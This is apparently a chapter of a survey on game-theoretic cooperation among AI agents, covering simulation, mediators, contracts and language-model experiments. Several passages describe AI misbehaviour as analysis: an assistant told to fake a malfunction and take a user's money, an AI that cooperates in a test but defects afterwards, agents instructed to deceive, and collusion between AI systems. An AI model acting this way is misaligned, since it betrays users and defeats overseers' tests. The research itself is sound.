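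A program that relies on proof can cooperate with one that relies on simulation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) proves this for DupocBot and εGroundedFairBot. If DupocBot cooperates, εGroundedFairBot does too, whether it acts at random or copies. By the same argument as before, DupocBot can therefore prove that εGroundedFairBot will cooperate, and both do. Two developers could choose different designs without consulting each other, and their programs would still cooperate. But proof is much harder to use than simulation with real AI systems, because simulation only requires running the system, while it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network.

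### Paying to simulate

Simulation may be costly, and sometimes only one side can do it. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) analyse an example in which Alice has 100,000 dollars in savings and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage them. If the AI cooperates, it makes 50,000 dollars in profit, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take all 150,000 dollars. Bobble releases some of the code, so Alice can pay a programmer 7,000 dollars to simulate the AI and then hire it only if it cooperates. The table gives payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

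| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates it first** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice walks out. If she always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save the fee by trusting it blindly. In equilibrium, both therefore randomise. If Bobble defects with probability *d*, blind trust lowers Alice's average payoff by 100,000*d* dollars compared with free simulation. This equals the 7,000-dollar fee when *d* is 7 per cent. Bobble gets 25,000 dollars by cooperating and 150,000 by defecting against blind trust, so it is indifferent when Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five. On average Alice gains 16,250 dollars and Bobble 25,000, so both do better than if she walked out.

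Alice's rate of simulation depends only on Bobble's payoffs, so a lower fee doesn't make her simulate more often. If the fee fell to 1,000 dollars, she would still simulate five times out of six, but Bobble would defect only 1 per cent of the time and she would gain 23,750 dollars. If the fee is above 20,000 dollars, simulation is not worth it and Alice walks out.

Even when simulation is cheap, the bad equilibrium remains. If Alice expects Bobble to defect, she walks out without paying for a simulation, and Bobble gets nothing whatever it does. Bobble could remove this equilibrium by paying her slightly more than the fee. She would then always simulate, and Bobble would always cooperate. Alice would gain about 25,000 dollars and Bobble about 18,000.

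Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation allows both sides to gain in a broad class of trust games, where the only obstacle is that one player can't trust the other. In other games, simulation can hurt. If the players' interests are completely opposed, only the simulator benefits. In the next example, the first player chooses a row and can simulate the second, but only the second benefits.

| | Left | Right |
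|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Left is dominant for the second player, so the first chooses Down and gets 2. If the first player always simulates, the second can choose Right, knowing that the first will see this and respond with Up. The second player's payoff rises from 1 to 2 and the first player's falls from 2 to 1.

Simulation can also harm both players when cooperation depends on privacy. In the previous section's double auction, a seller that could simulate the buyer's agent would learn the highest price the agent accepts and demand that price. The buyer would gain nothing from the sale and might stay out of the auction, in which case the seller would lose the sale too.

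### Playing against a copy

An agent that knows it faces an exact copy may have a reason to cooperate without reading or simulating anything. The copy will presumably make the same choice, so each gets 2 if the agent cooperates and 1 if it defects. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what one should expect on learning that one had taken it, so it recommends cooperating. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. It recommends defecting, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's, and defecting adds 1 to the agent's payoff whatever the copy does. Philosophers have debated such conflicts since Robert Nozick drew attention to them in 1969.

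The dispute matters less to a developer who supplies the same agent to both sides. The developer's choice of program causes both actions, so even causal reasoning favours a program that cooperates with its copies. But a principal who can privately alter one copy faces the original dilemma again. Similarity also doesn't help in every game. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, identical agents crowded onto the same server and wasted the other.

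Most agents will face others that are similar but not identical. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, represent this with *b*, the probability that the other player will switch strategy if this one does. Suppose both plan to cooperate and one considers defecting. The other also defects with probability *b* and otherwise keeps cooperating, so the average payoff from defecting is *b* + 3(1 − *b*) = 3 − 2*b*. This is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if *b* is above 1/2. If both plan to defect, switching to cooperation yields an average of 2*b*, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection if *b* is above 1/2. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium of this kind when *b* is above 1/2.

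The researchers told nine language models how similar their opponent was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Without this information, all but GPT-4o almost always defected, as in Tewolde and colleagues' tests. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, usually because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, but never at 100.

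Some of these differences may come from what models assume an opponent does when it doesn't match their choice. Most assumed it would defect, in which case cooperating is better above a score of 50 per cent. A few assumed it would do the opposite of what they did. Cooperating at a score of *b* then yields 2*b* and defecting yields 3 − 2*b*, so cooperating is better only above 75 per cent.

The models were poor at judging whether a score was informative. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku cooperated even when told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. A dishonest counterparty could therefore gain by inventing a high score.

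Kundu and colleagues also let the models estimate their similarity themselves from each other's answers and reasoning. On a set of very hard exam questions, the models judged themselves much more similar than their answers were. When the researchers computed the similarity score from actual agreement, the models almost always defected and earned an average of 1.02, compared with 1.62 when they used their own estimates. Overestimating similarity helped these models, but a model that only seemed similar could exploit it.

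### Simulated agents and erased memory

Alice's test works only if the AI can't tell a simulation from the real game, because otherwise it could cooperate in the test and defect afterwards. Not knowing which one it is in gives it a reason to cooperate. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) develops this idea with a device that shows two agents a simulation of their own encounter before they play a Prisoner's Dilemma. A single simulation doesn't help, because agents that have watched one know that they are real and can safely defect.

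The researchers therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on. At each level there is a small probability, say 1 per cent, that the device does not run another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. Only the real agents' actions affect the payoffs. An agent has a 1 per cent chance of being real, however many simulations it has watched.

Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. An agent that defects gets 3 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above it see the defection and defect too, so it gets 1. Its average payoff is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02, compared with 2 for cooperating. Cooperation remains an equilibrium as long as the probability of refusal is at most 1/2. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the game is equivalent to an infinitely repeated one, so it also has unfair equilibria. For example, an agent could threaten to defect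 unless the other lets it win at every tenth level.

An agent has imperfect recall if it forgets what it previously knew or did. This is unusual in game theory but easy to produce in software, since an operator can erase an agent's memory and run it again. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein illustrated the consequences in 1997 with an absentminded driver who comes to two identical exits and can't remember at either one whether it is the first. In a common version, leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. A driver who always leaves gets 0 and one who never leaves gets 1. If the driver continues with probability *p* at each exit, the average payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², which peaks at 4/3 when *p* = 2/3. The absentminded driver therefore does best by randomising, which a driver with a good memory would never need to do.

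The driver's decision at an exit also depends on how likely they think it is that they are at the first one. Under this plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time. If every arrival counts equally, the chance of being at the first is 1/(1 + 2/3), or 60 per cent. Continuing is then worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 and leaving is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. If every trip counts equally instead, the chance is 67 per cent and continuing seems better. A driver who reasoned this way would always continue and get only 1. Philosophers disagree about which way of counting is right, most famously in the Sleeping Beauty problem, and the choice affects how an agent that might be one of several copies will act.

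### When programs know less about each other

Real agents will often have only partial information about one another, such as test results or the name of the underlying model. Duclaux and colleagues studied how much information cooperation requires. They are mainly worried about collusion between AI systems, where more cooperation is worse.

Their experiment used eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The payoffs were those in the first section's table, except that they were 0 for mutual defection and −1 for a player who cooperated alone. When the programs could read each other's code in full, the game had equilibria with complete cooperation, with partial cooperation and with none. To see which would emerge, the researchers used replicator dynamics, a model of a population in which strategies with above-average payoffs become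 more common. Every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. In most of them, DupocBot coexisted with the program that always cooperates and with one that cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate with the always-cooperating program.

The researchers then replaced the code with a signal that made some opponents more likely than others. A signal with a transparency of 0 gives no information about which program the opponent is, and one with a transparency of 1 identifies the program exactly. The signals reflected similarities either in how programs behave or in how their code is written. Each program had a probability threshold, called its caution, and cooperated if it assigned at least that probability to opponents it would cooperate with.

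| Caution | Signal | Lowest transparency with full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | Code | 0.07 |
| **0.5** | Behaviour | 0.14 |
| **0.8** | Behaviour | 0.48 |
| **1** | Either | 1 |

Cooperation fell abruptly when the information available to programs dropped below certain thresholds. With a caution of 0.8 and behavioural signals, every simulated population cooperated fully at a transparency of 0.48, but all equilibria at 0.47 involved mutual defection. Below the thresholds, populations defected except in a few narrow ranges, where they cycled.

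The sharp threshold, however, depends on an unproven assumption about how long certain proofs must be, because that length determines the outcomes of two pairings. If the assumption is false, full cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but no single threshold separates it from defection.

The low thresholds may also depend on the fixed list of eight programs. A real opponent could write a new program that looks cooperative but defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the only possible outcomes are those of the original game. Information about another agent therefore supports cooperation only if it is hard to fake. Test results are weak evidence if the agent can recognise a test, and so is a model's name if the principal can change its instructions.

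### Neural networks as players

One objection is that current AI agents run on neural networks, and nobody can read billions of numerical weights the way they can read the two rules at the start of this section. Simulation avoids this problem in principle, but it requires access to the weights or a faithful copy. Alternatively, the agent can write a short program to play in its place.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, written in Python, and asked models to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 per cent after they scrambled all the names,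 so the models did not depend much on labels. They were less accurate on programs that use randomness, as εGroundedFairBot does. The test also leaves out the harder task of predicting how a program would treat the model's own program, which it may be analysing in turn.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2 agents write programs to play each other. Over ten rounds, the agents revised their programs after seeing the opponent's previous code. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where useful. The deceptive agents tried to exploit opponents more often but gained little from it. In replicator dynamics based on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over a population and remain stable. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximise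 their payoff won. Readable code therefore didn't guarantee that honest agents would win. The programs also examined their opponents' code less after the first round, since the agents could adapt between rounds instead.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each player's strategy is a document in plain English rather than code. A language model reads both players' documents and decides whether the first player splits a sum of money equally or keeps it all. Glass assumes that extra money matters less to a player who already has a lot, so with a sum of 60, the recipient gains about five times as much utility from an equal split as the giver loses.

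In a tournament of nine strategies, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the most successful strategy was to share with exactly those who would share in return. It shared with eight of the nine strategies, counting itself, and eight shared with it. The strategy that always shared received a share from only five, because some strategies refused to share with those who share with exploiters. The strategy that never shared received a share from one and came last. When two copies of the winning strategy met, their rule allowed both to share or both to refuse. A formal program needs Löb's theorem or a random element to settle which happens, but the judge simply decided that they would share.

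This judge is also the main weakness of the experiment as a model of real agents. It applied each document faithfully, so no player could publish one strategy and follow another. A real agent could publish a cooperative document, run on different instructions, and get the full payoff from defecting. The same is true of published code, unless the other side can verify that the agent is running it.

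## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Most AI agents will deal with others whose code they cannot read or run. People are in the same position and often cooperate anyway, because they expect to meet again, care about their reputation, let an intermediary act for both sides, or sign a contract. Each of these is a mechanism, here meaning a set of rules added to a game, that can make cooperation an equilibrium even for entirely selfish players.

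### Repetition

Suppose two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, and after each round they play another with probability δ, called the continuation probability. Both use the grim trigger strategy, meaning they cooperate until either of them defects and then defect in every later round.

The game lasts 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. If both players cooperate throughout, each expects 2/(1 − δ). A player that defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later round, which comes to 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

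2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. A defector gains 1 point once and loses 1 point in every later round, so the players need to expect at least one later round on average. If δ is 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting 7.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. Conitzer and Oesterheld use a version in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and defecting alone gives the defector 4. The gain from defecting is still 1, but the loss in each later round is 2, so a δ of 1/3 is enough.

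The threat in grim trigger is credible, because once one player defects for good, the other would only lose by cooperating. The threat in tit for tat, which Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments made famous, is not. Suppose δ is 0.8 and one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by mistake. If the other retaliates, the two take turns defecting, and the retaliating player gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, for an average total of 8.3. If it ignores the mistake, both return to cooperation and its average total is 10. Two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires every player's strategy to be a best reply at every point the game could reach.

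An operator of software agents can undermine the threat by erasing their memories. If δ is 0.8 and the operator wipes both agents' memories after 40 per cent of rounds, a punishment continues into the next round with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. This is below 1/2, so an agent does better by defecting, even though the agents will meet just as often.

Repetition, like readable code, also makes many other outcomes possible. The folk theorem, actually a family of theorems, shows that players who are likely enough to meet again can sustain almost any feasible payoffs above the minimum that each can secure for itself. Tennenholtz proved roughly the same result for programs. For example, two players might agree that one may defect in every third round while the other always cooperates. They would average about 2.33 and 1.33, both above the 1 from mutual defection.

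The players therefore have to settle on the same equilibrium, a problem game theorists call equilibrium selection. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each player may choose an equilibrium that slightly favours itself, and the combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. If each player in the example thinks it is the one allowed to defect, both defect in the third round. Each regards the other's move as a breach, and both defect from then on. Standard learning algorithms don't solve the problem, since they have tended to learn mutual defection in experiments with repeated games.

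Some games also happen only once. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of nuclear war and suggest that players could prepare for such a game by disarming, which in game theory means giving up possible actions one at a time. Each player gives up an action only after checking that the other has taken its previous step, and the steps must be small enough that neither gains by stopping partway. Disarming can fail, and working out whether it will succeed in a given game is computationally hard.

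### Reputation

If players change partners every round, the victim of a defection may never meet the defector again. Cooperation then depends on indirect reciprocity, in which a player's later partners reward or punish it for how it treated others. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) surveys such models and emphasises that the scope for cooperation depends on what agents know about one another and which punishments are available.

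First-order information is a record of what a player's partner did in the past. Suppose players cooperate only with partners who have always cooperated. A player who meets a known defector is supposed to defect, which earns it 1 point more than cooperating. But this defection goes on the player's own record, where future partners can't distinguish it from an unprovoked one, so the player loses 1 point in every later round. This loss outweighs the gain when δ is above 1/2, the same condition that makes cooperation worthwhile, so the player does better to cooperate with the defector than to punish it.

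Higher-order information includes whom the partner was playing when it defected, what that player had done before, and so on. It allows players to follow a norm called standing, which Robert Sugden described in 1986. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting against somebody in good standing. Two players cooperate if both are in good standing, and otherwise both defect. Punishing a defector no longer harms the punisher's record, so a selfish player will do it for the extra point.

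Players who cooperate with everyone are a further problem, because they don't punish. A known defector gets 3 from each of them and 1 from everybody else. If these unconditional cooperators make up more than half of the population, the defector averages more than the 2 that an honest player earns. The other players can adopt a stricter norm, under which a player also loses its standing by cooperating with a known defector. To apply it, they must know what standing their partner's earlier partners had when those games were played. That depends on those partners' own earlier games, so the chain of records can become very long. Software can store and search such records more easily than people can, but an agent still has to interpret them correctly.

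News of a defection also takes time to spread. Suppose a defector can exploit new partners for *k* rounds before anyone starts punishing it. It gains 1 point in each of those rounds and loses 1 in each later round. Cooperation therefore holds only if at least half of the expected rounds come after the news has spread, which requires δ^*k* ≥ 1/2. With a δ of 0.8, cooperation survives a delay of three rounds (0.8³ = 0.51) but not four (0.8⁴ = 0.41).

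In *Maximal Cooperation in Repeated Games on Social Networks* (2015), Moon and Conitzer studied cooperation when news travels along the links of a network. They proved that there is a single largest set of players who can cooperate forever in equilibrium, and gave an efficient algorithm for finding it. On random networks, this set tended to contain either everybody or nobody, and a small change in δ or in the value of cooperation could switch it from one to the other. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider repetition a brittle solution for this reason.

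A simpler example shows how such a collapse can happen. Suppose each player has four partners, must treat them all alike, and learns of defections immediately. If all four partners cooperate, a player gains 4 by defecting and loses 4 in each later round, so it cooperates when δ is at least 1/2. If one of the four always defects, the later loss is only 2 per round, and the player cooperates only when δ is at least 2/3. Now suppose one player in a large, connected network always defects. That player's partners keep cooperating if δ is 0.7, so defection doesn't spread. If δ is 0.6, they stop cooperating, then their partners stop, and eventually nobody cooperates.

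### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. In the formal definition in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), each player chooses an action and whether to delegate, and the mediator may replace the actions only of players who delegate. An equilibrium of this enlarged game is called a mediated equilibrium. Navigation apps could play this role in traffic, since an app that many drivers follow can route them as a group.

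In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. The table gives the resulting payoffs.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating earns as much as defecting if the other player cooperates or defects, and 1 point more if the other player delegates. It is therefore never worse than defecting, and it always earns more than cooperating directly. Both players can safely delegate, in which case each gets 2. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to defect gains nothing by delegating.

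The mediator has to control the players' moves, because if it only recommended cooperation, defecting would still be the dominant strategy. The players must also trust it to follow its announced plan. If it sometimes cooperated by mistake on behalf of a lone delegator, delegating could be worse than defecting.

With three players, a mediator also has to deter each player from staying out while the others delegate. Suppose each player has 1 point and can keep it or contribute it to a common fund, which returns half a point to every player for each contribution. If all contribute, each ends up with 1.5, and if nobody does, each has 1. If the mediator contributes the delegators' points whenever at least two players delegate, the third can stay out, keep their point and end up with 2, while the two delegators get 1 each. If the mediator contributes only when all three delegate, a player who stays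 out gets 1 instead of 1.5, so all three delegate.

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same pattern when agents and mediators learned by trial and error. Without a mediator, the agents always defected. With a naive mediator, two of three agents committed and the third exploited them. The group reached its best outcome when the mediator was trained under an added constraint that prevents agents from profiting by staying outside. But if a rule requires everyone to delegate, any player can stop cooperation, so in a large group one faulty agent could make it fail.

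### Contracts

Players can also agree on payments that depend on what they do. For example, a contract could require a player who defects alone to pay an amount *t* to the player who cooperated.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | *t*, 3 − *t* |
| **Defect** | 3 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator when 2 is more than 3 − *t*, and against a defector when *t* is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any payment above 1, so cooperation becomes the dominant strategy. If both players cooperate, neither pays anything. With a payment of 1.5, for example, a lone defector and its victim each end up with 1.5.

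Once both players have signed a contract, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, whereas it remains one under repetition or mediation. Players can still end up defecting if one refuses to sign because it expects the other to refuse.

Somebody must also observe the players' actions and collect the payments. If a court or payment system catches a defector only 40 per cent of the time, the payment has to exceed 2.5 to have the same average effect. An agent without money of its own can't pay this, so its principal would have to be liable or leave a deposit.

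It matters that both sides accept the contract. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) analysed what happens if each player can instead make binding promises of payment on its own. They assumed that promises cost nothing to make, everyone knows all the payoffs and courts enforce every promise, the conditions under which Coase expected an efficient deal. They found that the outcome can still be inefficient, because each player designs its promises to benefit itself.

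In one of their examples, two players, A and B, can each contribute to a shared good. If both contribute, each gets 2. If only one does, that player loses 1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0. A can promise to pay B slightly more than 1 for contributing, and can commit to not contributing by promising B a large payment if A contributes. B then contributes alone, and A keeps almost 3. Either player could do this, so each would want at least that much to forgo it, but they have only 4 to share if both contribute.

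Whether one-sided promises can produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the payoffs, so Tewolde and colleagues' conclusion from this work that they cannot is too general. With the payoffs in the first section, the same manoeuvre yields at most 3 − 1 = 2, no more than mutual cooperation, so one-sided promises can still support cooperation. Qin (2005), in *Penalties and Rewards As Inducements To Cooperate*, likewise sorts Prisoner's Dilemmas into four classes, depending on whether penalties that players impose on themselves and rewards they offer each other can induce them to cooperate.

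Jackson and Wilkie suggest that where one-sided promises fail, we should expect other institutions to emerge, such as limits on the contracts people may offer or third parties whose rulings bind both sides. One such limit is a rule that a contract takes effect only if everyone signs it.

### One theorem for four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues proved that if a game has an outcome that every player prefers to one of its Nash equilibria, the players can obtain that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium under either mediation or contracts. If δ is high enough, the same holds for repetition and for reputation with higher-order information.

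The proofs all use strategies that resemble grim trigger, in which everyone plays their part in the better outcome unless someone deviates, after which they all return to the original equilibrium. Under mediation and contracts, the players must also choose a mediator or contract, so they propose and approve only the right one and play the original equilibrium if another wins. With first-order information alone, the researchers could prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, which may depend on threats that players would not want to carry out.

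The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that players will reach it. Under every mechanism, the social dilemmas still have a subgame perfect equilibrium in which all players always defect and reject any contract.

### Testing the mechanisms on language models

The single-shot results from *CoopEval* in the first section were the baseline for a larger experiment with more than 50,000 decisions. Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, and counted Gemini as two models because it played both with and without reasoning. These models date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind today's best, so the exact scores may be out of date.

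The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the small Traveler's Dilemma from the first section, the three-player contribution game above and a trust game. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the return. If both cooperate, each gets 10. If the partner keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. If neither cooperates, each gets 4.

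Each model was told to maximise its own points and saw neutral labels in place of the actions' names. Every combination of models played three times. In the repetition and reputation games, δ was 0.8 and the models could see the last three rounds. This δ is high enough for cooperation in all four games. The trust game has the highest threshold, 0.625, because a partner that keeps everything gains 10 once and loses 6 in each later round. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, the players voted for every design they approved of, and they then played under the winner. A contract took effect only if everyone signed it.

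The table gives average payoffs, with 0 for universal defection and 1 for full cooperation. The last column shows the average after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, with the models as the competing strategies.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Contribution game | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
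| **Reputation, higher-order** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| **Reputation, first-order** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts have the highest average mainly because of the contribution game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts, mediation and repetition perform similarly, and in the trust game repetition does best. Unlike repetition, mediation and contracts need an enforcer, and the comparison also favours them because the experimenters' software carried out every mediator's plan and collected every payment.

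Selection made cooperation nearly universal under repetition, mediation and contracts, but without a mechanism it removed the little cooperation there was. The researchers could not run this test for reputation because partners changed every round. In one run of the contribution game with contracts, Qwen earned the second-highest payoff when all models were equally common but the second-lowest at the end, so its early success depended on the initial mix of partners. The final scores suggest that low averages in the mixed population came largely from models that selection later made rare. They don't show that cooperation would survive an agent built to exploit it, because selection could only change the shares of the six models already present.

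### Why the mechanisms performed differently

Of these mechanisms, a contract requires the least reasoning from an agent once everybody has signed. The agent only has to compare its own payoffs, because cooperating is best for it even if the others make mistakes. With repetition, it has to predict how its partner will react in later rounds, and with reputation, it has to predict how strangers will interpret its record.

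Agents must first design the contract or mediator, but one good design is enough for the whole group. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The models' proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did, 94 per cent of the time in the contribution game and 81 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the trust game, where contracts did worse than repetition, only 50 to 67 per cent of each model's proposals did so, except for Claude's.

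Mediation scored lower than contracts largely because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even to a well-designed mediator. GPT-4o averaged 0.24 under mediation, while Gemini without reasoning averaged 0.85. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best choice but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". After selection, the gap between mediation and contracts disappeared.

Contracts also produced more unequal results, because payments can move points from one player to another. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned from full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56. In the contribution game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed, although this figure varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A principal whose agent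 signs too readily could therefore be worse off than without a contract, even if the group gains.

Reputation failed from the first round in two of the games. Before anyone had a record, most models withheld their contribution or undercut their partner at least half the time. Later, they nearly always defected against partners who had just defected, as a reputation system requires. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so a good record was not rewarded.

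The models cooperated slightly less often when given the higher-order information that the theory requires. They may have struggled with the nested histories in their prompts, which listed a partner's games, the games of that partner's earlier partners, and so on. People may have a similar limitation, since experiments suggest they mostly judge others by first-order information. However, Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave more under a form of indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity, the opposite of what the models did.

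The models' response to δ also contradicts the theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with first-order reputation, the average payoff was 1.54 points when δ was 0.7 and 1.32 when it was 0.9, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. Under repetition, changing δ made little difference. The models probably did not calculate whether δ exceeded the threshold, so a designer can't rely on small changes in δ having the predicted effect.

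Reputation may still be useful for AI agents. Visible payment histories may explain why buyers in the *Diagon* market seldom underpaid for adequate work. Tewolde and colleagues also tested a stag hunt in which each player gets 5 if everybody hunts together. The models averaged 3.67 without a mechanism and 4.96 with first-order reputation. With contracts they averaged only 4.33, because GPT-4o and Qwen still often failed to hunt together. A record of past behaviour may be enough when agents only need to know which equilibrium the others will choose. A contract can then add complexity without solving a problem the agents have.

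## How language models play, compared with humans and with theory

The language models in the previous section gave little reward for a good reputation and did not respond to the continuation probability as a selfish player should. People also depart from standard theory, and behavioural game theory is the branch of economics that models these departures. Its models are a useful benchmark for AI agents because each predicts a different kind.

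### Three models of human play

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that many people dislike unequal outcomes, which economists call inequity aversion. In their two-player model, a player's utility is its own payoff, minus α for each unit by which it is behind the other player, or minus β for each unit by which it is ahead. They assumed that β is no larger than α, so being behind is at least as unpleasant as being ahead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, the row player's utilities become:

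| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −3α |
| **Defect** | 3 − 3β | 1 |

Cooperating with a cooperator is at least as good as defecting if 2 ≥ 3 − 3β, or β ≥ 1/3. Defecting is always better against a defector, so two players with a β above 1/3 are in a stag hunt. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, a player cooperates only if it expects the other to cooperate with a probability of at least 5/6.

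Level-k reasoning limits how many steps a player thinks ahead. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, and each higher level gives the best reply to the level below it. In Basu's Traveler's Dilemma, if level 0 names 100 dollars, level 1 names 99, level 2 names 98, and a player must reach level 98 to name the equilibrium of 2. Most of the game theorists who played it named 95 or more, which takes at most five steps.

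This version of level-k predicts the same claims whatever the size of the bonus, but in the laboratory people claimed much less when the bonus was large. Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, can explain the difference. In this model, players make mistakes, but they make costly mistakes less often, and each player takes the others' mistakes into account. If the other traveller claims 180 cents, claiming 200 instead of 179 loses 9 cents when the bonus is 5 cents, but 159 cents when the bonus is 80.

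The usual formula for players' mistakes is softmax, which language models use to pick tokens, with expected payoffs in place of token scores. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting pays 1 more whatever the other player does, so at a temperature of 1 a player cooperates 27 per cent of the time. No positive temperature raises this above 50 per cent. A player that cooperates more than half the time must have some reason to cooperate, such as inequity aversion.

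### What people do

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive offer, so a selfish proposer offers almost nothing. In experiments, proposers typically offer 40 to 50 per cent, and responders reject offers below 20 per cent about half the time. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder with α = 1 rejects any offer below a third of the sum.

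In the trust game that Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995, an investor could send any part of 10 dollars to a partner. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the partner decided how much to return. Selfish players would send and return nothing. The investors sent 5.16 dollars on average and got back 4.66, an average loss of 50 cents.

In public goods games, each player divides an endowment between a private account and a common fund that benefits everyone. People usually contribute around half at first and less in later rounds. Contributions tend to stay high if players can pay to punish those who give little.

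These figures describe people playing with people. In an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues with 3,552 participants, people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew that their partner was a language model, as Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) report in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*

### Language models in repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 144 kinds of two-player games for ten rounds each. The models were told the number of rounds, and the options had neutral names, F and J. All three models did best in games where both players prefer the same outcome. They also scored well in the Prisoner's Dilemma family, but did poorly in games that require taking turns.

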